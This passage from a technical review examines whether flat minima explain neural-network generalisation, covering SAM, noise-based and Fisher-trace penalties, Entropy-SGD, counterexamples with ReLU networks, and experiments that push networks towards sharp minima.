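| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |

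The improvement was consistent, but smaller for networks that already had strong regularisation or extensive pretraining. It could disappear when training with and without SAM used the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had an error of 22.5% after 100 passes with SAM and 22.3% after 200 passes without it. SAM helped most when some training labels were wrong. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly changed, it raised accuracy on clean test images from 26.2% to 77.9%.

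SAM also found flatter minima. In a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. But following the SAM objective more closely did not lower the test error. Taking five uphill steps instead of one reached points with a higher training error, yet the CIFAR-10 test error was 2.77% either way. The update in step 4 leaves out the uphill step's dependence on w. When Foret and colleagues included this dependence, the test error rose.

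"Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization" motivates SAM with a PAC-Bayes bound, but this bound can't explain the results. Its complexity term grows with k log(1 + |w|²/ρ²), where k is the number of weights. For the earlier CIFAR-10 network with 1.65 million weights and ρ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1 once the norm of the full weight vector is above 0.018.

### Worst-case steps and random noise

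Adding random noise to the weights before computing each gradient is a simpler way to favour flat minima. Training with this noise penalises the Hessian trace, by the half-trace formula. Foret and colleagues found that SAM gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than random steps of the same length.

However, the strength of the penalty depends on the step's direction as well as its length. Suppose the Hessian of a network with 1.65 million weights has a largest eigenvalue of 24 and a trace of 1,000. A step of 0.05 in the steepest direction raises the loss by 0.03, while a random step of the same length raises it by less than a millionth on average. The random step would need to be about 200 times as long to raise the loss as much.

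Zhang and colleagues list SAM as a penalty on the largest eigenvalue, but this depends on how many examples share an uphill step. Consider a network with one output and a squared-error loss that fits an example exactly. The Hessian for that example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which is therefore both its largest eigenvalue and its trace. If every example has its own worst-case step, the average rise in loss is

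½ρ² tr(H)

A random step of length ρ gives ½ρ² tr(H)/k, so both methods penalise the trace, but SAM penalises it k times as strongly. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) cites proofs that SAM with a batch size of one is biased towards minima with a low trace when the learning rate and ρ are small. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) uses this result to support using the trace as the measure of flatness.

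Foret and colleagues found that SAM worked better when it computed each uphill step from fewer examples. Sharpness computed over small groups of examples also predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness computed over the whole training set. Both findings suggest that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the full training loss isn't what matters most.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from training with random weight noise, compared with ordinary small-batch training. They suspect that the randomness of the noise obscures the penalty on curvature. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature 1 with respect to some weight. Moving the weight by 0.1 changes the loss by 0.105, and moving it by −0.1 changes the loss by −0.095. Curvature contributes only 0.005 to each change, and a single random step can't separate that from the slope's contribution. Averaging the two changes cancels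 the slope's contribution and leaves 0.005. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that noise in opposite directions penalises the trace better.

### Penalties based on volume and the Fisher matrix

Entropy-SGD is closer to the original coding argument because it rewards low-loss volume. Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, maximise the *local entropy*

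F(w) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ|w − w′|²) dw′

where γ sets how far the integral reaches from w. At a minimum with a quadratic loss, this is −L(w) − ½ log det(H + γI) plus a constant. The Gaussian formula for the information in the weights contains a determinant of the same form, with the prior variance in the role of 1/γ. Local entropy has no position term, though, because the integral is centred on the current weights instead of a fixed prior.

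Chaudhari and colleagues estimate the gradient by taking 5 to 20 noisy training steps from w, with a force that pulls back towards w, and averaging the points visited. They then move w towards that average. The resulting networks had about the same test error as strong baselines, and recurrent networks trained about twice as fast. Jia and Su (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Local Minima Characterization and Regularization*, note that the method did worse than its baseline on CIFAR-10. Directly favouring volume therefore did not clearly reduce test error.

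Jia and Su start from the log determinant of the Fisher matrix, but training could lower this by pushing the smallest eigenvalues to zero, so they penalise the trace, which bounds the determinant from above. They estimate the trace by splitting each batch into eight parts and averaging the parts' squared gradient norms. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the test error of a plain convolutional network from 8.5% to 7.6% and that of a DenseNet from 4.6% to 4.4%. On reduced-size ImageNet images, the error of a Wide ResNet fell from 35.5% to 35.0%. Each penalised update took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary one.

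This penalty resembles SAM more than one would expect from its derivation. To first order, SAM's uphill step raises the loss by ρ|g|, so both methods penalise large gradients on small groups of examples. Jia and Su also offer a PAC-Bayes bound, but the theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the training data, and theirs is uniform over a region around the trained minimum.

*Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact gradient for an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. Following this gradient gave minima about as flat as those SAM found. The formula covers only two-class networks with one hidden layer, so it can't yet be used to train large models.

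### When the flattest networks fail

If flatness causes good generalisation, the flattest networks that fit the training data should generalise well. Wen and colleagues tested this on a simple task. Each input has d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using a squared-error loss and measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. The experiments used d = 30 and 100 training examples.

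| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| No offsets in the hidden layer | Yes | Yes |
| Offsets in the hidden layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with an extra condition on the training set | Yes |
| Offsets and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The offsets allow a network to memorise its training examples. Every input is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and a unit with an offset can be active at just one corner. A network can therefore use one hidden unit for each training example and output 0 for all other inputs. It then fits the 100 examples but fails on the rest of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Without an offset, each unit is active for half of all inputs, so it cannot be active for only one example.

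Another network with offsets needs only four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two inputs, and gives the right answer for every input. Wen and colleagues prove that both networks have the lowest trace of any that fit the data, about 22.3 for d = 30. In both, exactly one unit is active for each training example. The trace depends only on the sizes of that unit's output and outgoing weight, which can be the same in both networks.

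The information in the weights distinguishes the two solutions, although the trace does not. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the position term |w|²/2 is about 34 nats for the four-unit network. For the memorising network it is at least 56,000 nats, because a unit that is active at only one corner needs a large negative offset. The example therefore counts against the trace as a measure, but not against the coding argument, which includes the norm as well as the curvature.

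The experiments fit this interpretation. In the network with offsets, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but generalised much worse. Its test performance began to fall after 4,000 passes through the data. Weight decay penalises the norm directly, which may have kept training away from memorising solutions.

Layer normalisation divides the hidden units' outputs for each input by their overall size. With it, a memorising network can still be among the flattest solutions, yet networks trained with SAM generalised almost perfectly. SAM must therefore have had some effect besides reducing the trace, but Wen and colleagues do not know what it is. Their task is artificial and their networks are small, but one counterexample refutes the claim that the flattest solutions always generalise.

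### Training networks away from flat minima

Making networks sharper on purpose gives a different kind of evidence. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) began with *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked the relative flatness of its last layer (a high value means a sharp minimum). The value stayed high while the network memorised the training data, then dropped steeply at about the time validation accuracy rose.

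This timing does not show which change caused the other, so Han and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the measure from the training loss, which made training favour sharp minima. In place of the exact relative flatness κ, they used its upper bound

|W|²|h|²(1 − |p|²)

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, h the features it receives and p the predicted probabilities. To keep training stable, they fixed |h| at 1 and capped |W|. All the networks still fitted nearly all of their training data.

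| Network and data | Validation accuracy, ordinary | Validation accuracy, penalised | Measured sharpness | Highest value the cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 2,210 | 2,250 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 22,213 | 22,275 |
| TinyBERT, movie-review sentiment | 44% | 38% | over 700 | 720 |
| DistilGPT2, movie-review sentiment | 45% | 37% | over 600 | 720 |

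The last column follows from the formula, since 1 − |p|² is at most 1 − 1/K for K classes. Sharpness can come this close to its limit only if |W| is near the cap and the predicted probabilities are nearly uniform. The CIFAR-10 value would result if the network gave the correct class a probability of 22% and split the rest evenly. (The penalty softens the probabilities, so the original value could be 42%.) So besides changing curvature, the penalty made the networks far less confident than ordinary ones, which could have affected their accuracy.

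After 200 passes through the data, Han and colleagues removed the penalty from the CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy recovered to about 78%, and the sharpness fell to 1.9. But they also raised the learning rate tenfold, switched to a falling schedule, introduced weight decay and stopped fixing |h|. Any of these changes might have contributed to the recovery.

Other settings gave mixed evidence. Raising the cap on |W| lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 75% at a cap of 20 to 60% at 50 and about 50% at 100, as expected if sharpness does harm. But with a tenth of the usual penalty, sharpness stayed high and accuracy was only slightly below 78%. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation, at least as measured by this bound. Han and colleagues call it "potentially necessary" and acknowledge that encouraging flatter minima does not improve accuracy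 much.

### A penalty that treats identical networks differently

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Vicente Opazo identifies another problem with this penalty. The softmax shift adds the same vector to every row of W. This changes every class score by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. But the shift can make |W|², and therefore the penalty, arbitrarily large.

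The shift also changes how the penalty affects training. The penalty's gradient has one part that enlarges W and another that changes the probabilities. Only the second part scales with |W|², so two networks with identical predictions can receive very different updates. With three or more classes, adjusting the penalty's strength generally can't correct this, because it scales both parts equally.

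Opazo demonstrated the effect in 45 pairs of networks, including transformers and simpler networks trained on arithmetic, as well as CIFAR-10 classifiers. The networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a shift had made the penalty 100 times as large in one of them. After both took one training step with the same data and settings, their predictions differed in every pair. In the networks trained on subtraction, 15% to 21% of the predicted answers no longer matched. In five complete CIFAR-10 networks, the probability of some class differed by at least 0.99.

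With the centred penalty, which first subtracts the average row from every row of W, the paired networks still made the same predictions after the step, apart from rounding error.

A hundredfold difference is much larger than the roughly 10% found in ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. However, maximising the penalty makes the shared part of the rows grow at every step. With Han and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings and nearly uniform predictions, the shared part would roughly quadruple with each pass through the data until it reached the cap. When Opazo capped only the centred part of W, the shared part grew out of control within four passes in all five runs.

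Opazo also repeated the longer CIFAR-10 experiment. The penalised networks were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones, and gained 11.9 points after the penalty was removed and the training settings changed. The suppression of generalisation was therefore large and reversible. A delay like grokking also requires the network to memorise its training data before it generalises, and the evidence for this was weaker. Three of the five runs memorised the data but fell short of the required ten-point accuracy gap, and the other two reached the gap without memorising the data. Two versions of the centred penalty met both conditions, one in one of five runs and the other in two of five.

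On modular addition, none of the penalised runs showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, although three had not begun to generalise by step 100,000. In another test, Opazo kept the measured sharpness about 100 times higher in one network of each pair by changing only the shared part of the rows. In all five pairs, both networks began to generalise at the same step, so high measured sharpness need not delay generalisation.

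Opazo separately shows that a published robustness guarantee based on the same bound can underestimate a rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

### What changing a parameterisation-dependent measure can show

When sharpness depends on the parameterisation, we can make a network sharper in several different ways. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂w₁x, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the trace from 2 to about 100 without changing the test error. We could raise the trace just as much by changing the product w₁w₂, but that would change the predictions. The effect on test error therefore depends on how we increase sharpness, and an experiment shows only the effect of the method it used.

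This also applies when a method lowers sharpness. If the two-weight network has already fitted its single training example at (10, 0.1), a penalty on the trace can move it to (1, 1) without changing its function. Part of the fall in the largest eigenvalue under SAM, from 24 to 1.0, could also reflect a change of scale. The lower test errors are good evidence that SAM works, but they do not show that it works by finding flatter minima.

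An invariant measure removes only some of this ambiguity. Opazo's centred penalty gives the same value for every shifted version of a network, but it still contains the factor 1 − |p|², so raising its value can make the network less confident. To attribute a change in test error to flatness, we would also need to compare networks with equally confident predictions and the same training schedule.
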